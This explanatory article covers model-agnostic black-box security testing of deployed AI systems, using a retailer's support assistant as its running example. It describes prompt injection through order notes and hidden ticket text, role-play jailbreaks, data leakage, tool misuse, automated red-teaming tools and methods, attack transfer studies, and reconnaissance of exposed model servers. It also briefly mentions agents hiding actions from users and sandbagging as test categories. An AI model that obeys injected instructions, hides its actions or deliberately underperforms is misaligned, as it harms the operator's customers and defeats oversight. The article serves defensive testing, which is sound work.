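# Model-agnostic security testing of AI systems: automated reconnaissance, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP coverage, and the limits of black-box tests

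## What a deployed AI system exposes to an outside tester

Model-agnostic security testing of AI systems means attacking a deployed AI product through its ordinary inputs and outputs, with tools that work the same way whichever model the product uses. The tester has no source code, model weights or internal logs. They send text, and sometimes images or files, and use the responses to try to work out whether an attacker with the same access could do damage. The target is the whole deployed system, which is usually a language model rented from another company plus everything the operator has built around it, where the customer data and money tend to be.

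Security testing of AI systems grew out of penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its own systems and report how they did it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats the AI version as a specialised form of that work. AI security testing also grew out of research on adversarial machine learning, which examines how crafted inputs or corrupted training data make a model fail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, maintains a taxonomy of this field.

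MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026) describes ATLAS as a taxonomy of threats specific to AI. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks, including the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026.

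### The parts of a support assistant

For example, a customer might ask a retailer's support assistant where a parcel is, using the web chat on the retailer's site as the interface. The retailer's software puts a system prompt before the question, which is about a page of hidden instructions on tone, the returns policy and subjects to avoid. Then, in a step called retrieval, it searches the shop's help pages and the notes attached to the customer's orders, and adds the best matches. It sends all of this to a language model that the retailer does not name.

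The model can answer straight away or produce a request to run a tool. This assistant has one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. If the model requests a lookup, the retailer's software runs it, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until there is an answer to show the customer. Guardrails, which are filters outside the model, check the customer's message before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the customer. Logs should record all of this.

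| Part | Visible from outside? | What an outsider has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Yes | The chat window, message limits, error texts, response times, traffic between browser and server |
| System prompt | Through behaviour | Tone, subjects the assistant declines, now and then a passage of the prompt repeated in an answer |
| Model | Through behaviour | Writing style, typical mistakes, habits of refusal |
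| Retrieval | Through behaviour | Answers that track the wording of a help page or an order note |
| Tools | Through behaviour and effects | Order details in an answer, a refund arriving on a card |
| Guardrails | Through behaviour | Stock replies, answers that stop halfway |
| Logs and alerts | No | Nothing |

The middle rows are harder to interpret than the table suggests. If the assistant declines to discuss a product recall, the cause may be the model's training, a line in the system prompt, or a guardrail that replaced the real answer with a polite refusal, and the three can look identical from the chat window. Tool use is even harder to verify. A model can write "your refund is on its way" without having called the refund tool, so the tester has to check whether the money arrives.

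An insider can run checks that someone with only the chat window cannot. For example, OWASP's *AI security testing* describes a support ticket with hidden white-on-white text instructing the system to fetch a database password and put it in the reply. The matching check is whether the password tool ran and whether a later action sent data outside. An outsider also cannot tell whether the attempt set off an alarm, so an outside test can miss a working defence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as tool use. He reasons that attackers have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal them early.

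An outsider's capabilities matter as much as what the outsider can see. NIST's taxonomy separates several capabilities, including query access (sending inputs to the system) and resource control (changing documents or web pages that the model will later read). Some users have more query access than others. A developer who uses a model through a programming interface may be able to adjust how random its choices are, or see the probabilities behind each word, while a visitor to the retailer's web chat can do neither. But the visitor may well have a little resource control, since the assistant reads order notes and the checkout page has a box for delivery instructions. Anyone who can place an order can therefore put text in front of the model without opening the chat.

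### Instructions and data in one stream

That delivery box is a security problem because the system prompt, the help page, the order note and the customer's question reach the language model as one long sequence of text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the operator's instructions and the user's input are both strings of ordinary language, so the model cannot tell them apart by data type. Developers can mark where each passage came from and train the model to give the operator's passages priority. Both measures help, but neither creates a separate channel for instructions, because the model still computes a likely next token (a word or a fragment of one) from everything in the sequence.

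Security people often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack dating from the 1990s in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. NIST calls the two flaws similar, but David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query, which passes the user's text to the database so that it can never run as a command. He argues that language models have no equivalent and may never get one. The two positions are compatible, because NIST is describing the cause and David C is worried about the fix, but his should shape a tester's expectations. If no complete fix exists, learning what a successful injection can reach is more useful than finding that an assistant is open to some injection.

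His preferred comparison is the "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them. His remedy is to limit the deputy. He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that has just read a customer's delivery note should be able to do only what that customer could. OWASP's *Input threats* describes a related test, the "Agentic Rule of Two", which says one session should combine at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change something or communicate externally. The retailer's assistant combines all three whenever it reads a customer's note, looks up an order and issues a refund, so a person should be supervising it under that rule.

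### Four kinds of attack

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type them into the chat (direct injection) or leave them in something the model will read later (indirect injection). David C's example of indirect injection is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. To test the retailer's assistant harmlessly, a tester could place a test order, write a note in the delivery notes box asking the assistant to end its answers with a remark about the weather, then open the chat and ask when the parcel will come. If the answer includes a remark about the weather, text in an order note can steer the assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners have ranked prompt injection as the top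 risk three times in a row, although recorded incidents are still relatively few.

A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its safety training or the operator's rules forbid. For example, if the system prompt bans jokes about rival shops, a tester might still get one by asking for a short play in which a shopkeeper tells it. Role-play is an old jailbreaking technique. Cheah mentions the "Grandma attack", in which the user asks the chatbot to play a grandmother to get material it would otherwise withhold.

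Data leakage means that the system reveals information to someone with no right to it. To check for it without using real customers' data, the tester opens two accounts, attaches an invented gift message to an order in one, and asks about that order from the other. If the assistant returns the message, it has revealed one customer account's data to another. The system prompt can leak too, and NIST calls deliberate attempts to obtain it prompt extraction.

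Tool misuse is when an attacker gets the system to use one of its tools in a way the operator did not intend. To test for this, the tester buys a mug on a test account, lets the returns period run out, and tries to talk the assistant into a refund anyway. David C suggests judging the risk by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tool. Misuse of a refund tool could be expensive unless refunds are capped at a small amount, such as ten pounds.

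These classes overlap, which complicates counting tests by category. Prompt injection and jailbreaks are methods, while data leakage and tool misuse are results, so a probe that uses an order note to extract another customer's address belongs to two classes. Published schemes also divide attacks differently. NIST classifies jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack and lists some techniques several times because one technique can serve different goals. OWASP's testing guide describes the disclosure of sensitive data as a form of prompt injection. The four classes also leave out attacks on availability, which NIST includes, such as inputs that force a system to do so much computation that other users cannot get an answer.

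### Why the same input gives different outputs

A tester who sends the weather note twice may get a forecast only once, mainly because of sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, which in theory removes the randomness.

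A model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, as an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed. The company sent an open-weight Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

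The answers varied because of other users' traffic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen, and all the later text follows from that token. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds in its improved version against 26 for the standard software in a separate speed test with a smaller model.

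The retailer's outside tester controls neither the model's temperature nor the server load, and the live shop changes as order statuses update and staff edit help pages. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence. An attack that works one time in twenty will fail on a single try 95% of the time, but a real attacker can try again. OWASP's testing guide instructs testers to repeat their runs and report how often an attack reproduced, rather than a single pass or fail. However, *AVISE* (2026) cites a study which found that most security-testing frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event. Cheah also points out a mismatch between probabilistic outputs and security properties that are not probabilistic, such as the retailer's requirement that one customer never sees another's address.

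### Security, safety, and AI as the attacker

Not every bad answer is a security failure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks, and its analysis centres on an adversary, an asset and a vulnerability that connects them. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the returns period is 60 days when it is 30. The answer is evidence of an attack if someone planted the false figure in text that the assistant retrieves. If the model made the mistake without an adversary, the error is a matter for quality or safety evaluation. A security test therefore needs to state who is attacking, what they are after and what harm would follow. General safety evaluation covers any harm a system might do, with or without an attacker.

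*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats a threat as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a security assessment. It also warns that threat modelling alone is poorly suited to measuring the harms an AI system can cause. Confusing safety with security matters most when people apply results from one field to the other. A study of whether a bare model will write abusive text gives some evidence about the model's potential for harm, but almost none about whether a stranger can get a refund from a shop that deploys it.

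Much of the criticism of AI red teaming, the broader practice of simulated attack that includes these tests, concerns this gap. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports a finding that most efforts concentrate on jailbreaks and adversarial prompts, with little modelling of actual threats. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* adds that testers often focus on the model and ignore easier routes to the same end. For example, an attacker doesn't need a clever prompt if the refund tool accepts any order number sent to it over the web. OWASP excludes conventional penetration testing from its definition of AI security testing but recommends doing both on systems that use tools.

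In the testing described here, the AI system is the target. The same phrases are often used when AI is the attacker, as when software uses a language model to search a company's network for unpatched servers. The target in that case may contain no AI. Some test tools use a second language model to write the probes and a third to judge the replies, an arrangement that the systematic review describes as typical of automated red teaming. Even with these tools, the system under test is still the retailer's assistant.

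## What "black-box" and "model-agnostic" mean, and how the tools work

In a "black-box" test, the tester is outside the system and can only send inputs and observe outputs. A "model-agnostic" tool needs no knowledge of the target's model and works unchanged when the operator replaces it. The terms often appear together, because a tester who can't see the model will want a tool that doesn't depend on it. But either can apply without the other, since "black-box" refers to the tester's access and "model-agnostic" to the tool's assumptions.

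White-box testing is the other extreme, where the tester can inspect everything, including the model's weights. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, call white-box and black-box testing "open-box" and "closed-box". With the weights, a tester can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the model's output, and use those calculations to work towards a damaging input instead of guessing. Grey-box testing is anything in between. For example, the retailer might give a tester the system prompt and the list of tools but not the code or logs. The term covers so many arrangements that it means little in a test report without a list of what the tester had.

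A test can also be white-box for one part of a system and black-box for another. The retailer's own engineers can read the system prompt, the code and the logs, so their testing of the application is white-box. But they rent the model from another company and can't see its weights, so their testing of the model is black-box.

| | Tool needs no knowledge of the model | Tool depends on a particular model |
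|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | A script of refund requests sent through the web chat | Probes that imitate the internal formatting of one model family |
| White-box access | A search of the logs for refunds without a matching return | An input calculated from one model's weights |

Searching for unmatched refunds requires insider access, but it would work just as well after the retailer switched models. Anyone with a chat window can send the formatting probes, though they will probably do little against a model trained on a different format.

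### Three awkward cases

Suppose a vendor develops 200 probes by trial and error against one Qwen model, then sells them as a test for any chatbot. The software is model-agnostic by the definition above because it sends the same probes to every target. But the vendor chose the probes because they worked against that Qwen model, and they may be much worse at finding faults in other models. "Works unchanged" means only that the tool runs on any model. The evidence is mixed on whether it finds faults equally well in all of them.

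Another tool might first fingerprint the target, inferring its model from its behaviour, and then choose attacks to suit that model. The individual attacks are model-specific, but the tool as a whole is still model-agnostic, since the tester supplies no information and changes nothing when the model changes. The agent that Dheekonda and colleagues built does something similar when it recommends one kind of attack for reasoning models and another for models that resist single messages. However, two targets may receive different tests, so a tester can't directly compare attack success rates between them. If the tool misidentifies the model, it also chooses the wrong attacks.

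Suppose the retailer also has an image classifier that sorts photographs of returned goods into "damaged" and "undamaged". A chat-testing tool can't test it, whichever model is inside, because the tool sends sentences and the classifier takes images. A tool can therefore be model-agnostic only for a given kind of interface. Dheekonda and colleagues present a framework that handles both chatbots and classifiers through the same loop of proposing an input, sending it, scoring the result and revising, but the image attacks are separate algorithms. One of them, HopSkipJump, repeatedly alters an image and checks the predicted label to find where it changes. Success is also measured differently for these attacks, by how small an alteration was enough to change the label.

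Model-agnostic tests still need to fit the application. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* gives the example of a banking chatbot, for which the probes' success rate is meaningful only if they are about banking. A generic suite is much more likely to test whether a retailer's assistant will produce malware than whether it will give a customer a refund on somebody else's order.

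### The parts of a test tool

Dheekonda and colleagues count garak, PyRIT and promptfoo among the most widely adopted tools for this work. All three are open source.

- **garak** is a command-line scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it has more than 190 probes and can test anything from a bare model to a full application with guardrails and tools. The current version in early December 2026 is 0.18.0.
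- **PyRIT** comes from Microsoft's AI red team. PyRIT includes a command-line scanner, a browser interface and a Python framework for building custom tests. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates version 1.0.0 to July 2026 and version 1.1.0 to September. Microsoft (2025) has also built it into a product, the AI Red Teaming Agent in its Foundry platform.
- **promptfoo** runs tests that the user describes in a configuration file. Its maker was an independent company until OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the firm, subject to the usual closing conditions. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and to keep developing the open-source project.

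That purchase means all three tools have owners with a commercial stake in AI. A customer might reasonably wonder how rigorously OpenAI's tool will test OpenAI's models. Open code helps because outsiders can read the probes and scoring rules.

The tools have similar parts under different names. The table uses the test with the late refund on a mug.

| Part | Its job in the mug test | Name in garak | Name in PyRIT |
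|---|---|---|---|
| Target connector | Sends messages to the web chat and picks out the replies | Generator | Target |
| Probe generator | Supplies the request for a late refund | Probe | Attack technique |
| Transformation | Translates, encodes or rewords the request | Buff | Converter |
| Attacker model | Reads a refusal and writes the next message | Part of some probes | Part of some attack techniques |
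| Scorer | Judges whether the attempt succeeded | Detector | Scorer |

A tool is model-agnostic mainly because of its target connector. garak has ready-made connectors for the main model providers. For any other target, the tester specifies the web address and message format in a short file. The rest of the tool only sends and receives text. Connectors for real products can still fail in mundane ways. If the connector starts a new chat session for every message, an attack that needs five messages cannot work, and the report will show repeated refusals. If it keeps one session open all day, an early probe may affect the answers to later ones.

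The probe generator then takes the request from a stored list or has a language model write it. Transformations change the request's form but keep its aim. They might translate the refund request into Welsh, put it in a role-play, or encode it in Base64, which writes any data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. The reasoning is that models get most of their safety training on plain English, so a request that fails in English may succeed in another form. Dheekonda and colleagues distinguish transformations that follow a fixed rule from those that need a language model. Fixed rules are fast and give the same result every time. A language model produces more natural text, but its wording can change between runs, which makes findings harder to reproduce.

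Some attacks need a conversation, so an attacker model reads each reply and writes the next message. In PAIR, the attacker model uses the target's reply to rewrite each failed prompt. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, pursues several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, relying on the target's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies. In the mug example, the attacker might send a few messages about the returns policy, then some about exceptions for faulty goods, and then make the request.

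The scorer can be a keyword rule, a classifier or another language model, and each makes mistakes. A scorer that reads only the chat cannot determine whether a promised refund was actually issued. The report then adds up the scores. garak sends each prompt five times by default and prints a row for each probe with the number of acceptable responses over the total, such as 840/840. A single bad response marks the row as a "FAIL", so 839/840 and 0/840 get the same label.

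### Fixed lists and adaptive search

A static test sends the same stored prompts every time. It takes little effort and lets the retailer compare this month's results with last month's. But it covers only attacks that were known when the prompts were written, and model developers can train against published attacks. An adaptive test uses the target's replies to decide what to try next. It can find faults that nobody has listed, although its results are harder to repeat. garak includes both kinds. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* describes a system, ASTRAL, whose automatically generated tests exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than static suites.

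Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write adaptive testing as an optimisation problem. Let $M(p)$ be the target's reply to a probe $p$. A scorer $V$ gives each exchange a mark from 0 to 1 in each of $k$ categories of harm, and a weight $w_j$ reflects how much the tester cares about category $j$. The search looks for the set of probes $A = \{p_1, \dots, p_n\}$ with the highest weighted total:

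$$\max_A \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,V_j\big(p_i, M(p_i)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad |A| \le N_{\max},\quad D(A) \ge \delta,\quad C(A) \ge \gamma$$

The first condition limits the number of probes. $D(A)$ measures how different the probes are from one another, and $C(A)$ is the share of categories in which at least one probe scores above a set threshold. Without the last two conditions, the best strategy would be to find one attack that works and reword it repeatedly. For example, a tester who discovered that the retailer's assistant will joke about rival shops in a play could report only variations of that attack and never check whether order notes leak.

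For black-box work, the formula also needs the constraint $Q \le B$, where $Q$ is the total number of messages the tester sends and $B$ is the query budget. $N_{\max}$ limits the size of the final set, but every message uses up the budget, including drafts that failed and repeats of those that worked. Wei and colleagues gave every method the same query budget in their experiments, but their formula doesn't include it.

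Their $C(A)$ counts only categories in which an attack succeeded, whereas coverage ordinarily means the share of a list that a test has exercised. With six categories and their setting of $\gamma = 0.8$, the search has to succeed in at least five. If a target had weaknesses in only four, there would be no valid solution, however thorough the testing.

The search begins with seed prompts for each category. A language model writes new candidates from them and then mutates those by changing words, sentence structure or context. The tool keeps candidates that score higher or add variety, and stops when it runs out of budget or new attempts no longer improve the results.

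Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They report 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, against 23 for an existing automated method called AdvPrompter, 18 for attack templates, 12 for three human experts and 5 for random prompts. The comparisons between versions of their own system are more useful for someone choosing a tool:

| Version | Vulnerabilities | Categories reached | New attack patterns |
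|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, up to 1,000 probes | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 |
| No diversity condition | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 |
| No category condition | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 |
| Up to 2,000 probes | 49 | 6 of 6 | 12 |

Dropping the category condition reduced the number of vulnerabilities found by only three, to 44, but those 44 fell into just two categories. The total alone would barely show this narrower coverage. Doubling the number of probes added two vulnerabilities, so after the first thousand the tester would do better to spend the money on something else.

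These results don't closely match the retailer's problem. The main experiments used one bare model, and categories such as deceptive alignment (hiding its real aims) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) concern the model's conduct more than what a thief could take. In the team's example of data exfiltration, the model made up realistic personal details, which may be undesirable but doesn't reveal any customer's address.

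### A language model running the tests

Someone still has to choose the attacks, set up the tool and interpret its output. Dheekonda and colleagues handed most of that to an AI agent. The operator describes a goal in ordinary English, and the agent picks from more than 45 attacks, 450 transformations and 130 scorers, writes a script, runs it and summarises the results.

A test on Meta's Llama Scout used 68 goals covering harmful content and biased output. The agent used TAP, Crescendo and a related method called Graph of Attacks with Pruning, with four transformations and with none. Without the operator writing any code, it ran 674 attacks, each a series of attempts at one goal, for a total of 7,727 trials in about three hours.

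The headline attack success rate of 85% matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks, but a finding can have a score as low as 0.3 out of 1. The same results list 401 attacks as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. Even if all 421 jailbreaks and partial successes are findings, at least 152 findings must come from attacks that the system itself classed as refusals. Counting only full jailbreaks, the success rate is 59.5%, which is still a poor result for Llama Scout. The breakdown by method lists 100% for Crescendo and Graph of Attacks and 96% for TAP. No average of these is 85%, so the breakdown must be counting something else.

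The study did not test the cut "from weeks to hours" claimed in its title against a group of experts doing the same job by hand, and the authors acknowledge that they did not formally compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. One model, Kimi K2, served as both attacker and judge, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the attacks and the scoring. All three authors work for Dreadnode, which makes the agent, and using the agent requires access to Dreadnode's platform. They cite separate evidence for automation from a study that two of them also worked on. In its 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

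I would treat the three hours as a useful measure of how much testing one person can now start in an afternoon. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the retailer's assistant, because Llama Scout was a bare model with no order notes to leak and no refund tool to misuse.

### Whether one suite can serve every model

A vendor selling one test suite for all models needs attacks to transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one model also works on another. Researchers usually measure transfer as the share of attacks that work on a source model and also work on a target model, out of all those that work on the source. The most relevant data come from two large public competitions, because their participants attacked simulated agents that could use tools.

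*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, across 22 models and 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. In one scenario, an agent acting as a medical clerk must not reveal another patient's records, which is similar to the retailer's problem with order notes.

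The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack produced a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. These rates are much higher than 3.4% because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on many others, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, with only its harmful request changed, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

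A later contest shows where the vendor's claim fails, despite the favorable evidence so far. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. All the attacks were indirect injections, placed in content such as emails or web pages, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide what it had done from the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

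The team re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on 15 models, and the success rates depended heavily on which model the attacks had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. If the vendor with 200 Qwen probes ran them on an assistant built on Opus, it would probably get a clean report, which would be almost no evidence that the assistant was secure.

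Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that get past strong safety training also work on weaker models because they have to exploit something more basic. That seems plausible, though weak models are also vulnerable to most attacks. In the whole collection, 53% of attacks worked on Qwen3 VL. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to the next, which may make transfer look higher than it would be for attacks developed separately. The sample of 44 attacks is also too small to generalise from with much confidence.

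*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), a smaller benchmark, found the same asymmetry. On average, the other models were also hijacked on 82.5% of the tasks where an injection hijacked GPT-5, but many injections that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest. *JailBound* (2026) used software to tune jailbreaks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The jailbreaks transferred substantially to several open models from other families, but their success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only 20.8%. Filters around the commercial model may partly explain the lower rate.

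The method of attack matters as well as the model. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak methods, found that prompts from some methods, including PAIR, worked better on average against the target model than against the model used to create them. So buyers shouldn't dismiss a test suite just because it was developed on another model. They should ask which models the vendor used, how strong those models were, and how well the attacks worked on models not used to develop them.

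Even two models with the same training can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models, each with a billion parameters, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained three base models on each of 25 datasets, from different random starting points, and made two safety-trained versions of each base model using the same examples in a different order. They sent every model the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and checked whether the same prompts got past the refusals of different models.

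Two copies of one base model failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for two base models trained separately on the same data, and to 0.779 when the data also differed. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on a separately trained model in only 27% of pairs. But the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93% as often on another trained separately on the same data.

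These models are very small by commercial standards, and the study counted any failure to refuse as a success, so the exact figures may not carry over to a retailer's chatbot. Still, if the retailer's supplier replaces the model, the attacks that worked on the old one are a good place to start, but their ranking by success rate is a poor guide to which will work best on the new one. A tester who kept only the top three to save money may have discarded the one that now works best.

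## Finding an AI system and identifying its model

An attack that works on one model may fail on another, so testers usually want to know which model a chatbot runs before they choose their attacks. Sometimes they first have to find out which AI systems a company has. They call both jobs reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target to choose later attacks.

Passive reconnaissance relies on public material. The retailer might have asked for experience with a particular model in a job advert, or an engineer might have left a configuration file in a public code repository. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) also mentions research papers, technical blogs, app stores and the victim's own website. Active reconnaissance means probing the target, for instance by scanning the retailer's servers or questioning its assistant. In one of MITRE's examples, the adversary emails a company's service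 address and checks the reply for signs that an AI agent manages the inbox. Passive reconnaissance can still leave traces, because if the configuration file is on the retailer's own server, the logs may show who downloaded it.

### One job, two ATLAS tactics

In the 2026.07 version of its data file, ATLAS sorts adversary behaviour under 16 tactics, or aims. Two of them cover the work that testers call reconnaissance. Reconnaissance, the first tactic in the matrix, covers gathering information to plan future operations. Discovery is tenth, after tactics such as Initial Access and Privilege Escalation. It covers learning about an AI environment from the inside, and MITRE describes its objective as "post-compromise".

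| What the tester does | ATLAS technique | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the retailer's servers for AI services | Active Scanning | Reconnaissance |
| Works out that the assistant reads help pages and order notes | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Reconnaissance |
| Works out which family the model belongs to | Discover AI Model Family | Discovery |
| Looks for the wording of the system prompt | Discover LLM System Information | Discovery |

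A tester could do all of this in one afternoon without breaking into anything. Discover AI Model Family even includes reading about the model in documentation. The term "post-compromise" fits a public chatbot badly because anyone can start asking it questions, though it makes sense for an intruder looking around a company's network.

Testers call it active reconnaissance when one of them asks the retailer's assistant which model it runs. ATLAS classifies this as Discovery, even though nobody has compromised the system. The question isn't an attack, because the answer gives the tester no access, money or customer data, and ordinary customers ask the same thing out of curiosity. If the tester adds text meant to override the system prompt, the message becomes an attempted prompt injection, even if the requested information is harmless.

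Researchers don't apply the labels consistently either. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) defines Discovery as including model information but classifies fingerprinting as Reconnaissance in its own data. A test report is clearer if it names the technique as well as the tactic.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, has a simpler arrangement of eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes the second phase in the July draft as "Reconnaissance & Fingerprinting" and gives the example of inferring a model's family from how it refuses unsafe requests. The question to the retailer's assistant therefore belongs to OWASP's second phase and ATLAS's tenth tactic. The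 two schemes are compatible because OWASP describes the order of a test, while MITRE classifies what adversaries try to achieve.

### How scanners locate AI services

A scanner starts with ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, uses port 11434 by default, so finding that port open is a hint that a server runs Ollama. Other ports are less informative. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists port 8000 for three programs, including vLLM, which also runs language models.

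The scanner then looks for more specific clues, such as the page title, the browser tab icon, and the headers, which are lines of technical information that a server sends with each reply. Many programs also respond at characteristic paths (the part of a web address after the server's name). For example, a request to Ollama's path for listing models should return a list in a known format.

Error messages help too. A "401 unauthorized" reply means that the server requires a login, so the scanner can tell that something there is protected. Hou and colleagues received many "400 bad request" replies from Gradio, a toolkit for building demonstrations of AI models. They took these to mean that the service was reachable but wasn't designed for software to contact it in that way.

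None of this proves that a working language model is present. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, a 2026 study of devices at the edge of networks that use the newer internet address system, argues that port scanning alone is insufficient and counts a server as exposed only if there is evidence from both the application and the model. A scanner might check that the port is open, then that the replies look like Ollama's, and finally that the server offers a model.

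The tester doesn't always have to run the scan. Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine that indexes internet-connected machines. Looking up the retailer in FOFA is passive reconnaissance for the tester, since FOFA has already contacted the servers. It becomes active when the tester sends a request to one of the results.

The retailer rents its model, so a scan of its own servers probably won't find the model behind the support assistant. The scan might find a more serious problem, such as a forgotten test server where a developer once tried a different model with real order notes. To examine the live assistant, the tester can open the web chat and watch which paths the browser requests.

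### What is exposed, and who looks for it

In April 2025, Hou and colleagues found 320,102 public services across 15 programs for running or building with language models. Nearly half, 155,423, were Ollama servers. The total overstates the number of exposed models, because it includes about 29,000 servers running Jupyter Notebook or FastAPI, which are general programming tools. It is also a poor measure of how many organisations were careless, because one organisation can run many services. In one cluster, 6,206 of them shared two internet addresses.

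The team then sent requests without a login to a sample of servers for most of the programs. About 80% of the 384 Ollama servers responded, compared with 3% of the 362 vLLM servers. Three-quarters of the Ollama sample listed their models, and 57% responded at the paths for generating text. An outsider could therefore often identify the model from the server's list and then run it at the owner's expense.

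These figures are more than a year and a half old, and such counts vary widely. Elzer and colleagues report that another search engine, Shodan, showed nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers, while a separate study counted 152,137 over 362 days. A count over a year includes servers that have since gone offline, so it will be higher than a snapshot.

Elzer and colleagues set up four honeypots, decoy machines used only to record who contacts them, to see who looks for such servers. The decoys imitated Ollama from 29 June to 20 September 2026, with no language model behind them. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses, and 79% of the requests were for information about the models or the service. The most common prompts were simple sums, which the team thinks were meant to check that a model would answer or to gauge what it could do. About 4,100 prompts were questions about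 the model or its system, including "What model are you exactly?"

The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. The typical address sent a decoy only two or three requests, while one sent 63,690 to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total. Some of the traffic came from research scanners with no hostile purpose, but the decoys also recorded attempts to read private files and to install software for mining cryptocurrency. In addition, 45 addresses sent requests for the decoys to download models.

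Fewer than half of the addresses requested the server's front page. The team suggests that visitors may have already found the machines through a search engine and gone straight to the paths they wanted. If so, an owner can't count on seeing a scan before an attack. The honeypots are weaker evidence about the retailer's assistant, which has a login for order details and doesn't publish a list of models. They do show that people systematically search for open model servers, which is a reason to look for the retailer's forgotten test machine before they find it.

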